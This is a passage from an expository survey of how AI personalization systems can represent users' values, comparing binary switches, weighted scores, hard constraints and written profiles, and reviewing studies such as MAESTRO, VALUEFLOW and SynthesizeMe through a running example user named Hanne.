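It is less certain how far this applies to values, because most of the findings concern mental disorders and personality, and none of the review's 17 domains is devoted to values. Findings in the closest domain, a mixed one that includes racist attitudes, interest in science and a sense of vocation, strongly favoured a continuum. One exception is religious fundamentalism, which looked like a type in most of the findings about it. That would suit a switch between traditional and secular. But the replications all come from a single article, so Haslam and colleagues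 leave it off their list of plausible types.

Motivation is also related to values. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* (Stamovlasis, Vaiopoulou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same methods to about 2,000 Greek secondary school students. The students' goals, such as mastering a subject or outperforming classmates, looked continuous when tested one at a time, but the three methods disagreed when all the goals were tested together. Several results from a smaller sample of teachers were ambiguous, but no scale in either sample gave clear evidence of types.

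Some sociologists have nevertheless found types of people in value surveys. In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013) sorted 61,299 people from 33 countries by their answers to Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire. They used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups and that answers to different questions are unrelated within each group, then estimates the groups that best explain the data. They chose six classes, and every country had members of all six.

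The classes don't look much like poles. The largest class, with 38% of the population, has the weakest preferences. Its members' ratings differed from their own average by only 0.7 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in the class with the strongest preferences. Assigning each person to a pole would therefore treat a slight leaning as a firm position for more than a third of Europeans.

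Five of the six classes, which together contain 95% of the population, rated care for others above their own success on average. A binary setting that recorded which of the two a person values more would therefore be the same for nearly everyone. A developer could instead split users at the median, but then the system would label many people self-interested who put others first.

The number of types also depends on the analysis. The journal version, *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2015), reports five classes for 29 countries. Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014) give the strongest argument that the five are real. In *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, they repeated the analysis on surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012, with 155,467 respondents in all, and found five classes each time. The answers that characterized a class in one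 survey correlated at 0.976 or more with those of the matching class in another. They conclude that the classes reflect the natural structure of European societies.

Stable classes don't by themselves show that people fall into distinct types. Sorting Europeans into five groups by height every two years would also produce much the same groups each time, even though height is continuous. Latent class analysis includes a formal test of how many classes to use, but the test compares five classes with four or six, not with a continuum. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, make this objection to clustering methods in general, which impose categories on the data and can't show that those categories exist.

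In Rudnev and colleagues' results, two standard measures of fit kept improving with each class they added, well beyond the fifth. This is a further hint that values vary continuously, because dividing a continuum into more classes always approximates it better. But in samples this large, small flaws in the model could produce the same pattern.

Recruitment can also create false types in research on AI personalization. Toffalini and colleagues simulated a continuum, drew artificial participants from two separate groups and merged them, and the tests then indicated types that didn't exist. A study that recruited committed traditionalists and committed secularists would probably find two kinds of user for the same reason.

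The evidence favors a continuum as the default assumption for values, though most of it comes from research on other traits. Typologies may still be useful as summaries, and a researcher can use types without assigning each person to one. For example, *Whose Values Support European Institutions?* describes each European as a combination of several extreme types.

### Does rejecting one pole mean choosing the other?

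A two-ended switch also assumes that every step away from one pole is a step towards the other, which can be false even for people with strong views. In Personalized Soups, for example, the only alternative to "friendly, witty and funny" is "unfriendly", so a user who is tired of jokes in her answers has to choose rudeness. Learned embeddings that use a positive or negative weight for each trait make the same assumption.

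Psychologists encountered this problem in attitude scales that run from "bad" to "good". People who choose the middle may be indifferent, or they may be ambivalent, with strong feelings in both directions. In 1972 Kalman Kaplan proposed splitting such scales into two questions. The first asks how positive a person feels about something when she considers only its good side, and the second asks how negative she feels when she considers only its bad side.

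With two answers, $P$ and $N$, a researcher can measure ambivalence directly. A common index is

$$\text{ambivalence} = \frac{P + N}{2} - |P - N|.$$

It is high when both feelings are strong and about equal. The same arithmetic works for two opposed values if $P$ is a person's rating of tradition and $N$ her rating of novelty:

| | Tradition | Novelty | Position on a two-ended scale (difference) | Ambivalence |
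|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanne | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Someone who cares about neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A committed traditionalist | 6 | 1 | 5 | −1.5 |

With a switch that has no middle position, Hanne and the indifferent person would each get a pole more or less at random. The indifferent person won't mind which way an answer leans, but Hanne will object to an answer that dismisses either value.

Ratings of opposite values correlate only weakly, so there may be many users like her. Participants in the toxicity experiment also combined judgements that a designer might have treated as mutually exclusive. Of the answers they rated as emotionally aware, they rated 20.8% as toxic too. Toxicity isn't the strict opposite of emotional awareness, but a developer who had treated the two as opposite poles would have misread about a fifth of those ratings.

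A defender of two-ended switches can reply that people sometimes have to choose between their values. Hanne can't spend the same weekend at the family holiday and on a first climbing trip, and an adviser has to know which she would give up. Even ambivalent people can set a switch that is used only to break such ties. This is a good reply where one value usually wins. But Hanne would keep the holiday and climb the following week, so a switch set to match that choice would give the wrong answer on most weekends without a family holiday.

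On/off switches avoid the forced choice, because Hanne can turn on both values. But "off" could mean that she dislikes a value, that it ranks low for her or that she never opened the menu. A switch with "more", "default" and "less" at least separates dislike from never having opened the menu.

### How much a user can report

The best argument for coarse settings is that finer ones would record noise. Hanne may know that independence matters to her but not whether to rate it 5.3 or 5.7. If her answer changes from week to week, the extra digit adds no useful information.

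The questionnaire's average reliability of 0.72 implies a correlation of about 0.85 between a person's score and their true position. Splitting the scores at the median lowers that correlation to 0.68, so reducing even a noisy score to a two-way switch discards a good deal of information.

Splitting scores at the median also makes some errors worse. If scores are normally distributed, a reliability of 0.72 means that about 18% of people end up on the wrong side of the median. If the reliability between two sittings were also 0.72, about 24% of people would change sides the second time. With nineteen switches, each person would have four or five reversed on average, without having changed. A numerical score would move too, but for someone near the middle it would move only slightly, and the advice would change only slightly as a result.

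Letting a user set her own switches might work better than splitting her questionnaire scores at a cutoff. She can leave a setting on "default" when she has no clear view, so the system acts only on preferences she is sure of. That would suit the large class of Europeans with weak preferences. The noise argument therefore supports using few positions, but three (two poles and a default) rather than two.

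It also applies more to the question than to the stored value. A system can ask coarse questions and still store a finer score. If it asks three yes-or-no questions about security at different times and counts the yeses, the score has four levels instead of two, and the user never has to answer more precisely than yes or no.

### Hanne's settings

Suppose a product offers Hanne on/off switches for values and two-ended switches for style. She could fill them in within a minute:

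| Switch | Her setting | What the system no longer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | On | That it comes first in her career |
| Following rules | On | That it outranks independence in matters of law |
| Tradition | On | Which occasions belong to it |
| Novelty | On | That it yields to her grandparents' holidays |
| Advice: soft or blunt | Blunt | That she wants a 6 out of 10, and that harshness puts her off |
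| Never suggest revealing a friend's secrets | On | Almost nothing |

The first four settings are all accurate, but they also describe many people unlike her. When she asks whether to take an aggressive tax deduction, independence and rule-following are both on, and the settings don't show which one applies. The product could add separate switches for work, law, family, money and health, but nineteen values in five areas would require 95 switches, and few users would set them all.

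Poles work worst for bluntness. If the system takes the pole literally, Hanne gets advice at 9 or 10 on the bluntness scale. If that puts her off and she switches to the opposite pole, the advice is too soft, so neither setting gives her the tone she wants.

The switch captures her refusal to trade away a friend's privacy almost completely, because the refusal doesn't vary by degree. It can also serve directly as the constraint such a refusal requires.

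## Representing values as continuous dimensions

If five positions per value lose less than two, a system could go further and store a full weight vector. Suppose Hanne's weights are 0.7 for independence and 0.3 for security, and she asks whether to give up her job and go freelance. The system scores each possible answer from 0 to 10 on how well it serves each value. It then multiplies every score by the matching weight and adds the results:

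$$r(\text{answer}) = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_m s_m.$$

Here $s_1$ is the answer's score on the first value and $w_1$ is the user's weight for that value. The weights are usually non-negative and sum to 1. Researchers call this weighted sum linear scalarization because it turns several scores into a single number, or scalar.

| Answer | Independence | Security | Total for Hanne (0.7, 0.3) | Total for a user with weights (0.4, 0.6) |
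|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go freelance | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Stay | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The Bradley-Terry formula can use these totals directly. Hanne's gap of 2.4 gives a 92% chance that she prefers the first answer, and the other user's gap of −1.2 gives 23%. A reward model given each user's weights can therefore predict that the two users will disagree.

### The case for numbers

A weight vector records how strongly a person favours a value, which a binary setting cannot do. Someone with a weight of 0.55 on independence leans slightly towards it, while someone with 0.95 cares about little else, so a system can offer a compromise to the first person but not to the second.

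Because all users are weighted on the same list, a developer can also calculate how far apart two users are, or check whether people who put a high weight on tradition get worse answers than everyone else. Hanne can read her vector and object that 0.3 for security is too high. Adding a user takes almost no work, since the system needs only that person's weights and the model can stay the same.

These advantages depend on the scales that the weights multiply. If the security scorer in the example ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the totals for the user with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would be 3.72 for going freelance and 1.68 for staying. The advice would reverse even though her weights hadn't changed. The weights determine how many points on one scale offset a point on the other, so nobody can audit them without also seeing how the system scores answers.

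A more practical objection is that people don't know their weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that users seldom state explicit weights and that they expect a model to adapt without asking for them. A system can instead take the weights from a questionnaire or infer them from users' choices. Questionnaire scores need some care, because a rating of how important security is in general doesn't measure how much independence a person would give up for it in a particular decision.

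### One model for many weights

The first methods for language models trained a separate model for every set of weights, using the weighted sum as the reward. Later methods trained one model per objective and merged them, as Personalized Soups did with its poles, but used the user's weights to set each model's share of the merged model. A variant kept the models separate and combined their predictions for each next word, which required running all of them at once.

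Merging assumes that the average of two models behaves like a compromise between them, but nobody trains that compromise. The alternative is to give one model the weight of each objective along with the question. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, state these weights in prompts that begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". At each training step, their method, MAESTRO, draws a set of weights, puts them in the prompt and has the model answer. Separate reward models score the answer on each objective, and the weighted sum of the scores is the reward for reinforcement learning.

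The result depends on which weights are used in training. When Lee and colleagues drew mostly even mixtures, the model learned to trade harmlessness against helpfulness well, but it covered only a small part of the possible trade-offs between humour and helpfulness. Drawing more extreme weights fixed this narrow coverage. MAESTRO adjusts the choice of weights during training rather than fixing it in advance, shifting towards those on which the model currently performs worst.

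On one standard dataset, training a separate model for each of eleven settings took 102 hours on a single graphics processor, while merging took 18.5 hours and MAESTRO took 9. MAESTRO's trade-offs were as good as or better than those of the separate models. When asked which animals a person could hunt for fun, the model gave a list at the fully helpful setting, a similar list with a reminder to check local laws at an even mixture, and a refusal at the fully harmless setting.

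This is good evidence that one model can handle many different weights, at least for two or three objectives. But the objectives were properties of answers, such as humour, and automatic reward models did the scoring, so the experiment doesn't show that users recognized their own priorities in the results. Models trained with other methods may also respond less predictably to the weights. In an alignment task with more objectives, *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) found that two existing algorithms moved between trade-offs very irregularly as the linear weights changed. In that case, a user who moves a slider from 0.5 to 0.6 can't count on getting a slightly different answer.

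### VALUEFLOW and target intensities

A weight specifies how much a value counts against others. A system can also store how strongly an answer should express the value, as Kim and colleagues do in VALUEFLOW. It has separate components for finding values in text, measuring their intensity and steering a model to a requested intensity.

The first part, HiVES, turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts expressing similar values have similar lists. Its training texts cover Schwartz's values, a theory of moral intuitions, a philosopher's list of duties and a list of human rights. Each theory forms a hierarchy. Benevolence, for example, divides into caring and dependability. Seven language models placed every text in a hierarchy by vote, and people settled the remaining unclear cases. Training first moved texts from the same branch closer together, then linked the theories through 274 shared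 concepts, such as helping others. HiVES was over 20% better than a general-purpose embedding model and an earlier model for values at placing texts closer together when their values were closer in the hierarchy.

Measuring intensity is harder. In an example from Kim and colleagues, five language models rated how strongly the sentence "Stealing bread for my father who is going to starve" supports benevolence, and their ratings ranged from −10 to +10. Across a larger sample, models disagreed in 48% of cases about whether a text supported or opposed the value.

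VALUEFLOW therefore had language models compare pairs of texts for each of 32 values and pick the one that supported the value more, with about 30 comparisons per text. Kim and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to convert these choices into scores, which they rescaled to run from −10 to +10. The database has 320,000 entries. Rescuing people from concentration camps scores +8.5 for benevolence, and reporting a cheater in college scores +4.1 for justice. To score a new answer, the system has a judge model rank it among five texts from the database three times, then calculates the score that best explains the answer's positions.

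Comparisons reduced disagreement over the sign to 29%, which is still high. The scores had an average error of 1.4 points relative to people's own ratings, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 for four models that rated texts directly. When people chose between two texts, the scores matched their choices 85% of the time.

Kim and colleagues fit each value separately, so a +7 for tradition does not represent the same amount as a +7 for security. This matters for anyone who wants to use the scale as a weight vector, because the scores can be used to tell whether one answer is more traditional than another, but not how much security a user would give up for the more traditional one.

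For the steering tests, Kim and colleagues told ten models to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, with targets ranging from +2 to −2. Most models' answers shifted more easily toward the positive targets than toward the negative ones. Grok-4 and Gemma 3 shifted a long way in both directions, while Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly moved on benevolence and universalism even under strong negative targets. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

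Safety training may explain some of the reluctance, since refusals were most common at −2. It doesn't obviously explain the conformity results. In one test, answers meant to reject conformity still averaged +4.7, against +7.1 for those meant to favour it. When the models were told to reject conformity's two components, obeying rules and not upsetting people, the average fell to −1.7. So a user who cares little for conformity might get better answers from a profile that uses these two narrower values.

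When a prompt set targets for five values at once, the value with a target of +2 largely determined the answer, and values with negative targets mostly drifted towards neutral. The models therefore weren't treating the targets as a weighted sum, and they would probably follow a profile with one clear priority more closely than one with several moderate ones. The effect of a single instruction also faded over a conversation of 100 turns, so a system would have to repeat the profile.

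Kim and colleagues also tested whether intensities help predict opinions. They used 5% of the data in a collection of survey questions to build profiles for 22 demographic groups, then asked three models to predict each group's most common answers to the rest. Average accuracy was 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points higher with the profiles than with a prompt that only named the group. The gains were uneven, with Phi-4's accuracy rising from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups but falling from 60.3% to 57.2% for regional groups. Because the profiles describe groups, the result doesn't show how well the method would work for one person.

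### Learning weights from choices

Another line of work uses people's choices to infer both the weights and the number of different weight vectors needed to represent a population. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, applied this approach to 388 Swiss train travellers who had each chosen between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains.

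The method assumes that everyone agrees on how well a route serves each of three values (saving time, saving money and comfort) and that people differ only in how much weight they give each value. Neural networks learn to score routes on each value. At the same time, a clustering procedure repeatedly assigns each traveller to the set of weights that best explains her choices, then adjusts each set to fit the travellers assigned to it.

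A single vector for everyone reproduced 80.7% of the choices, and three vectors reproduced 84.5%:

| Group | Travellers | Time | Cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort first | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Time first | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Cost first | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

The groups make sense. Although the method hadn't used the purpose of the trip, business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the cost group. This also suggests that some of the weights describe the trip more than the traveller, since the same person may pay for speed on a business trip and look for a cheap ticket for a weekend leisure trip.

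The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by keeping a model legible. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained a network to predict choices without named values or linear weights, it reproduced 96.4% of them, even though it used one scoring function for all 388 people. They conclude that the travellers' choices are more complex than a linear weighting of simple values. But a flexible network can also fit chance patterns in 3,492 choices, so some of its advantage may not be real.

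Even the named weights need checking. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, and the method didn't specify which was more comfortable, leaving that to be settled in training the network. The single vector put almost all its weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the network's comfort ratings were shaped by this leeway, in which case "comfort" partly means whatever predicted the choices.

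A second paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to sequences of decisions. A single decision-making system takes a group's weights as input and acts accordingly. In a simulated fire, where firefighters had to balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs, the learned weights reproduced 96.8% of simulated people's preferences, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method. In a driving simulation, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%.

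Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave every simulated person linear weights, so their results can't show that people have linear value systems. Real people may want trade-offs that no linear weights would select. The researchers leave non-linear and context-dependent value systems to future work.

### A compromise that no weights select

Such trade-offs are easy to construct. Suppose a friend asks Hanne for an opinion on his novel, and an assistant drafts three replies for her, scored on candour and comfort:

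| Reply | Candour | Comfort | Total with candour weight $w$ | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists every flaw | 10 | 0 | $10w$ | 0 |
| Praises everything | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ | 0 |
| Mentions one flaw kindly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The third reply always totals 4 because the weights sum to 1. The first reply totals at least 5 if $w$ is at least 0.5, and the second totals more than 5 if $w$ is below 0.5, so no choice of weights ranks the third reply first. Yet someone who judges a reply by its weaker side would choose the third, because each of the others fails completely on one count.

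On a graph with candour on one axis and comfort on the other, the straight line between the two extreme replies passes through (5, 5). The compromise at (4, 4) lies between that line and the origin, so no weighted sum can score it above both extremes. A compromise beyond the line can score above both. If the third reply were at (6, 6), its weighted sum would be 6, which beats the first reply when $10w < 6$ and the second when $10(1-w) < 6$. It would therefore win for any candour weight $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

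No other reply matches the one at (4, 4) on both counts, so it belongs to the Pareto front, the set of options that can't improve on one objective without losing on another. When the front bends inwards, as it does here, linear weights never select the options in the bend. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) treats this as a serious problem for language models and proposes changing the weights during training, which reached better trade-offs in fewer steps than fixed weights. That helps a developer train the model, but it doesn't record that a particular user judges replies by their lower score.

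A defender of linear weights can point out that an assistant answers many times. An assistant that listed every flaw in half its replies and praised everything in the other half would average 5 on both counts, which beats 4. This argument is sound for a user who cares about averages, but it doesn't help Hanne's friend, who gets one reply. A better defence is that language models can write new replies, and a skilled writer can often find one that scores 6 on both. The limit of linear weights matters most where compromises are poor, such as when half an apology is worse than none.

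Weighted sums also can't represent some preferences for extremes over a compromise. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of someone who ranks three options in the order (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.7). The third option lies on the line between the other two, so every weighted sum either places it between them or ties all three, and no weights can put it last. If its scores were (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would reproduce the ranking. This change alters the spacing of the scores but not the order of the options on each value, which is another reason to examine the scorer as well as the weights.

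A different way of combining scores, Tchebycheff scalarization, suits users who judge an answer by its weaker side. It measures how far an answer falls short of the best achievable score on each value, multiplies each shortfall by that value's weight and picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights and a best score of 10 for both values, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for each extreme reply and 3 for the compromise, so the compromise wins. With a candour weight of 0.8, the reply that lists every flaw wins instead, so the user's priorities still affect the choice.

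*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, found that a smoothed version of this rule performed best when the Pareto front bent sharply inwards. But the rule needs the best achievable scores, which a system often has to estimate. Using it also requires knowing that the user wants balance, which the weights don't show.

### A preference for the middle

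A similar limit appears with only one dimension. Hanne prefers a bluntness of 6, but a single weight on bluntness gives the highest score to one extreme or the other.

Collecting more of Hanne's choices wouldn't help. Suppose she picks an answer rated 6 for bluntness over one rated 3, then picks the 6 over a 9. The first choice favours a positive weight and the second favours a negative weight of the same size, so the best fit is zero. The system would treat her as indifferent to bluntness, even though she has a precise preference.

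A squared term repairs this. If $b$ is an answer's bluntness from 0 to 10, its score becomes

$$12b - b^2 = 36 - (b - 6)^2.$$

The score is now 36 at a bluntness of 6, 27 at 9 and 20 at 2. In general, a score of $w_1 b + w_2 b^2$ with a negative $w_2$ peaks at $-w_1 / (2w_2)$, so the two weights can represent any ideal point and how much the user minds missing it. The score is still a weighted sum, now of two features, $b$ and $b^2$. If a system requires positive weights, the developer can use $-b^2$ as the second feature.

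The preferences a weight vector can express therefore depend on its features. Adding the lower of the candour and comfort scores as a third feature would make the reply at (4, 4) selectable too. But a developer has to think of the right feature in advance, and each addition makes the vector harder to read. The squared term also treats scores of 3 and 9 as equally bad. If harshness bothers Hanne more than softness, her vector needs another feature, such as a penalty that starts at 8.

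### Refusing to trade

In any weighted sum with positive weights, a large enough gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. If privacy has a weight of 0.9 and career success has 0.1, nine points of success make up for one point of lost privacy. Hanne would not reveal a friend's secrets for any amount of career success.

Baron and Spranca's protected values also tend to be insensitive to quantity. People who hold such a value often consider one violation about as bad as several, whereas a weighted sum makes ten violations ten times as bad as one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied reactions to taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against an ordinary one such as money. In a 2000 experiment, a hospital administrator had to decide whether to pay for a child's expensive transplant or use the money for other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of him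 if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the child. An assistant that tells Hanne it has weighed her friend's privacy against a promotion might offend her even if it then recommends silence.

The simplest reply is to make the weight very large. If a disclosure counts as 1 and all the other considerations together can never add up to more than 100, a weight of 101 is enough to outweigh them. This works when a violation either happens or doesn't, but if violations come in degrees, a breach of 0.01 subtracts only about 1 point, and a modest benefit outweighs it. Large weights also magnify errors. With weights of 0.99 on privacy and 0.01 on independence, an error of 0.1 in the privacy score outweighs a five-point difference in independence, so the system would choose between two harmless answers mostly by noise.

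Lexical priority ranks values instead of weighting them. The system compares answers on privacy first and uses other values only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts by the second letter only when the first letters match. This exactly expresses a refusal to trade privacy for other values, but it is even more sensitive to error, because the smallest difference in privacy scores determines which answer is chosen. A hard constraint avoids this problem by excluding some answers and letting the ordinary weights decide among the rest. That seems the best option for Hanne, and it means that part of her value profile is stored outside the vector. The developer still has to decide how likely a disclosure must be before the constraint excludes an answer.

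Some philosophers hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz proposes a test for two options when neither seems better than the other. If they are equally good, slightly improving one would make it the better option. If it doesn't, the two weren't equal, and Raz concludes that they can't be compared. Ruth Chang agrees that such options aren't equal but argues that they can be compared as "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

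A single weighted sum fails Raz's test because any improvement breaks a tie. A system could instead store a range of weights and recommend an option only if it scores highest at every weight in the range. Suppose a user's weight on independence is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the freelancing example, staying scores higher at 0.4 and going freelance scores higher at 0.6, so the system makes no recommendation. Raising the security of freelance work from 2 to 2.5 doesn't change this, as Raz's test requires. Going freelance scores higher across the whole range only if its security rises above 4. Using a range doesn't settle whether Raz or Chang is right, but it stops the system from attributing to the user a ranking they don't have.

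Raz also connects incommensurability with refusal, arguing that part of being a friend is being unwilling to put a price on the friendship. If he is right, Hanne's constraint has no underlying weight, however high, that a system could estimate by offering her larger and larger favours.

### Hanne as a formula

With these repairs, most of Hanne's profile fits on one line. Let $I$, $R$, $T$ and $N$ be an answer's scores from 0 to 10 on independence, rule-following, tradition and novelty:

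$$r = 0.3I + 0.2R + 0.2T + 0.2N + 0.1 \times \frac{12b - b^2}{3.6}.$$

The last term is her taste in bluntness, rescaled to 0–10, and the constraint on friends' secrets applies before any scoring. Tradition and novelty have separate weights, so she no longer has to choose between them. When she asks how to spend a holiday, though, equal weights won't make the system suggest a weak compromise over a purely traditional plan. If she raised tradition's weight to 0.21, the traditional plan would beat the novel one whenever they were otherwise equal, although she wants to alternate between them.

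The formula fails on Hanne's reversal between career and law. If a daring reading of the tax code scores 8 on independence and 2 on rules, and a cautious one scores 3 and 9, the daring reading wins by 2.8 to 2.7 with everything else equal, although Hanne would want the cautious one. Raising the weight on rules to 0.3 makes the cautious reading win by 3.6 to 3.0. But if she asks whether to start a project at work without waiting for approval, and the two answers have the same pairs of scores, she wants the daring one, and no fixed set of weights can produce both rankings.

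No fixed rule that uses only these scores can give both results, because the right answers differ even though the inputs are identical. This applies to fixed weights and to Tchebycheff scalarization.

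## Representing values as written profiles

A written profile can describe how Hanne's priorities reverse between career and law, which no fixed formula can do. For example, it might read, "Independence comes first in her career, and following the rules comes first in legal matters." A profile can also include exceptions and reasons, and a reason helps with cases that nobody listed. If the profile records that Hanne keeps her grandparents' holidays because they bring the family together, a model can suggest moving the dinner when a relative's flight is late. The model shouldn't suggest this if she keeps them because the date is sacred.

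A user can read and correct a written profile, and any capable model can use it without retraining. Models follow plain instructions about values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max with instructions to favour one value at a time in situations where values conflicted. The requested value became the most strongly expressed in all 20 combinations of model and value, including those for power and hedonism, which the models had initially disfavoured. A real profile is harder to follow because it covers many values and specifies when each applies.

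### How much a description captures

Sorensen and colleagues used an encoder to write a profile from some of a person's ratings, and a decoder to predict the person's other ratings from that profile. They left the encoder untrained, partly to keep the profiles in readable English. They trained the decoder on half of the people in each dataset and tested it on the other half.

For comparison, they trained another decoder that received no information about the person. Each prediction receives the same logarithmic penalty as in reward model training. The usable information in a profile is the amount by which it lowers the average penalty:

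$$I(\text{profile}) = \text{penalty without the profile} - \text{penalty with the profile}.$$

Suppose a decoder with no information about a person gives each of their actual ratings a probability of 0.50, for a penalty of 0.69. Reading the person's profile raises the probability to 0.60 and lowers the penalty to 0.51, so the profile contains 0.18 units of usable information. Reading the original ratings instead raises the probability to 0.64 and lowers the penalty to 0.45, so the ratings contain nearly 0.25 units. The profile therefore keeps a little under three quarters of the usable information in the ratings.

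The six datasets covered political opinions in the United States and Britain, hate speech, toxic chatbot answers, moral judgements and choices between chatbot answers. In the four large ones, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the usable information. The profiles also contained more usable information than a list of demographic details in four of the five datasets that included demographics. The exception was American political opinion, where knowing someone's political affiliation was already very informative.

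The 70% figure is weaker evidence for personal advice than it looks. In the moral judgements dataset, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as a rater, instead of using people, so a profile had to describe only one principle. The dataset closest to what a chatbot does, which covered choices between answers, was one of the two small ones with noisy results.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether people could share profiles. They took 100 profiles, calculated how well each predicted every person's ratings, and searched for the small set that worked best when everyone used the closest match. Two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51% about American opinions. Eight did roughly as well as giving everyone their own profile. Grouping people by shared profile predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar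 size. Sharing profiles lost much more information in the hate speech and moral judgements data.

Most people in the first two datasets may follow one of a few patterns, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. The individual profiles may also have contained little that was specific to each person. For example, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes a profile that a Llama 3.2 model wrote after reading 50 judgements by one annotator about whether a statement followed from a text or contradicted it. According to the profile, the annotator tends to choose "contradiction" when the statement and the text have opposing meanings. This is true of every competent annotator, because it is what the label means.

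### Written personas against learned embeddings

A chatbot usually has less to go on than a set of ratings. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, worked with users who had often made only 5 to 15 choices between pairs of answers. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model guesses which answer the user preferred and explains why. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong guess, then keeps the set that best predicts some of the user's other choices.
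2. The model turns the remaining explanations into a persona, a short description of the user.
3. The system tries out different sets of the user's past choices alongside the persona and keeps the most helpful set as examples.

A language model then reads the persona and examples and judges new answers on the user's behalf. Ryan and colleagues tested this on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and about 720 people from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. The table gives the percentage of choices that Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

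| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Persona only | 59.2 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Past choices only | 55.1 | 54.9 | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Persona and past choices | 61.6 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Learned embeddings (three methods at 8B, one at 70B) | 54.9–56.7 | 54.2–58.2 | 58.1 | 55.7 |

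Personas with examples did better than learned embeddings in three of the four columns. The exception was PRISM with the smaller model, where the best embedding method did better. The margins of error on Chatbot Arena are four to six points, so text has at most a modest advantage. The two approaches can also work together. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) describes a way to train profile writers so that their text also produces good embeddings.

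It isn't clear that the persona caused the improvement. It helped the smaller model, but with the larger one, a persona alone did slightly worse than no information about the person, and past choices alone did at least as well as the full method. A reward model trained on everyone's choices, with no information about the individual, beat every method in the table, scoring 63% to 71%. It was trained on thousands of comparisons from the same two sources, and adding personas made no reliable difference.

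Ryan and colleagues also checked the personas against what PRISM users had said they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o mini rated 56% of the larger model's personas a strong match for their own user, but it gave the same rating to 46% to 47% of randomly paired personas. Most of the apparent matches would therefore have occurred with another user's persona. The evidence for portability is stronger, since prompts written by one model usually worked with another, and even those from a model with 3 billion parameters helped GPT-4o mini.

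### Finding the right line

A longer profile could be more individual, but the reader then has to find the relevant part. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 18 value profiles of about 200 statements each from real answers to the World Values Survey. They combined these with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and concise or verbose. For 24 chatbot prompts, GPT-4o wrote answers from opposite sides of an issue and rewrote them in every style. Six models, some trained reward models and others general language models, had to choose the answer that suited the user.

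The best model chose correctly 42% of the time without a profile, just under 75% with the full profile, and over 99% with only the relevant lines. The last figure is so high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given just those lines. But this filter also ensured that the answers contained the necessary cues, so the drop of about 25 points with the full profile comes mostly from models failing to pick out and apply the right lines.

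When the prompt didn't specify whether values or style mattered more, the models also favoured answers that matched the user's preferred style over answers that matched her values, by an average of 33 percentage points. The bias was similar when the profile had four value statements and four style statements, so the number of value statements doesn't explain it. Hanne's taste for bluntness could therefore count for more than her priorities at work.

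All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and current models are much better at using long prompts, so the 75% figure is probably out of date. Selecting relevant lines still helps in newer work, at least with small models. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a correlation of 0.37 between users' priorities and the model's answers when the model was given selected values, compared with 0.29 when it was given the full profile.

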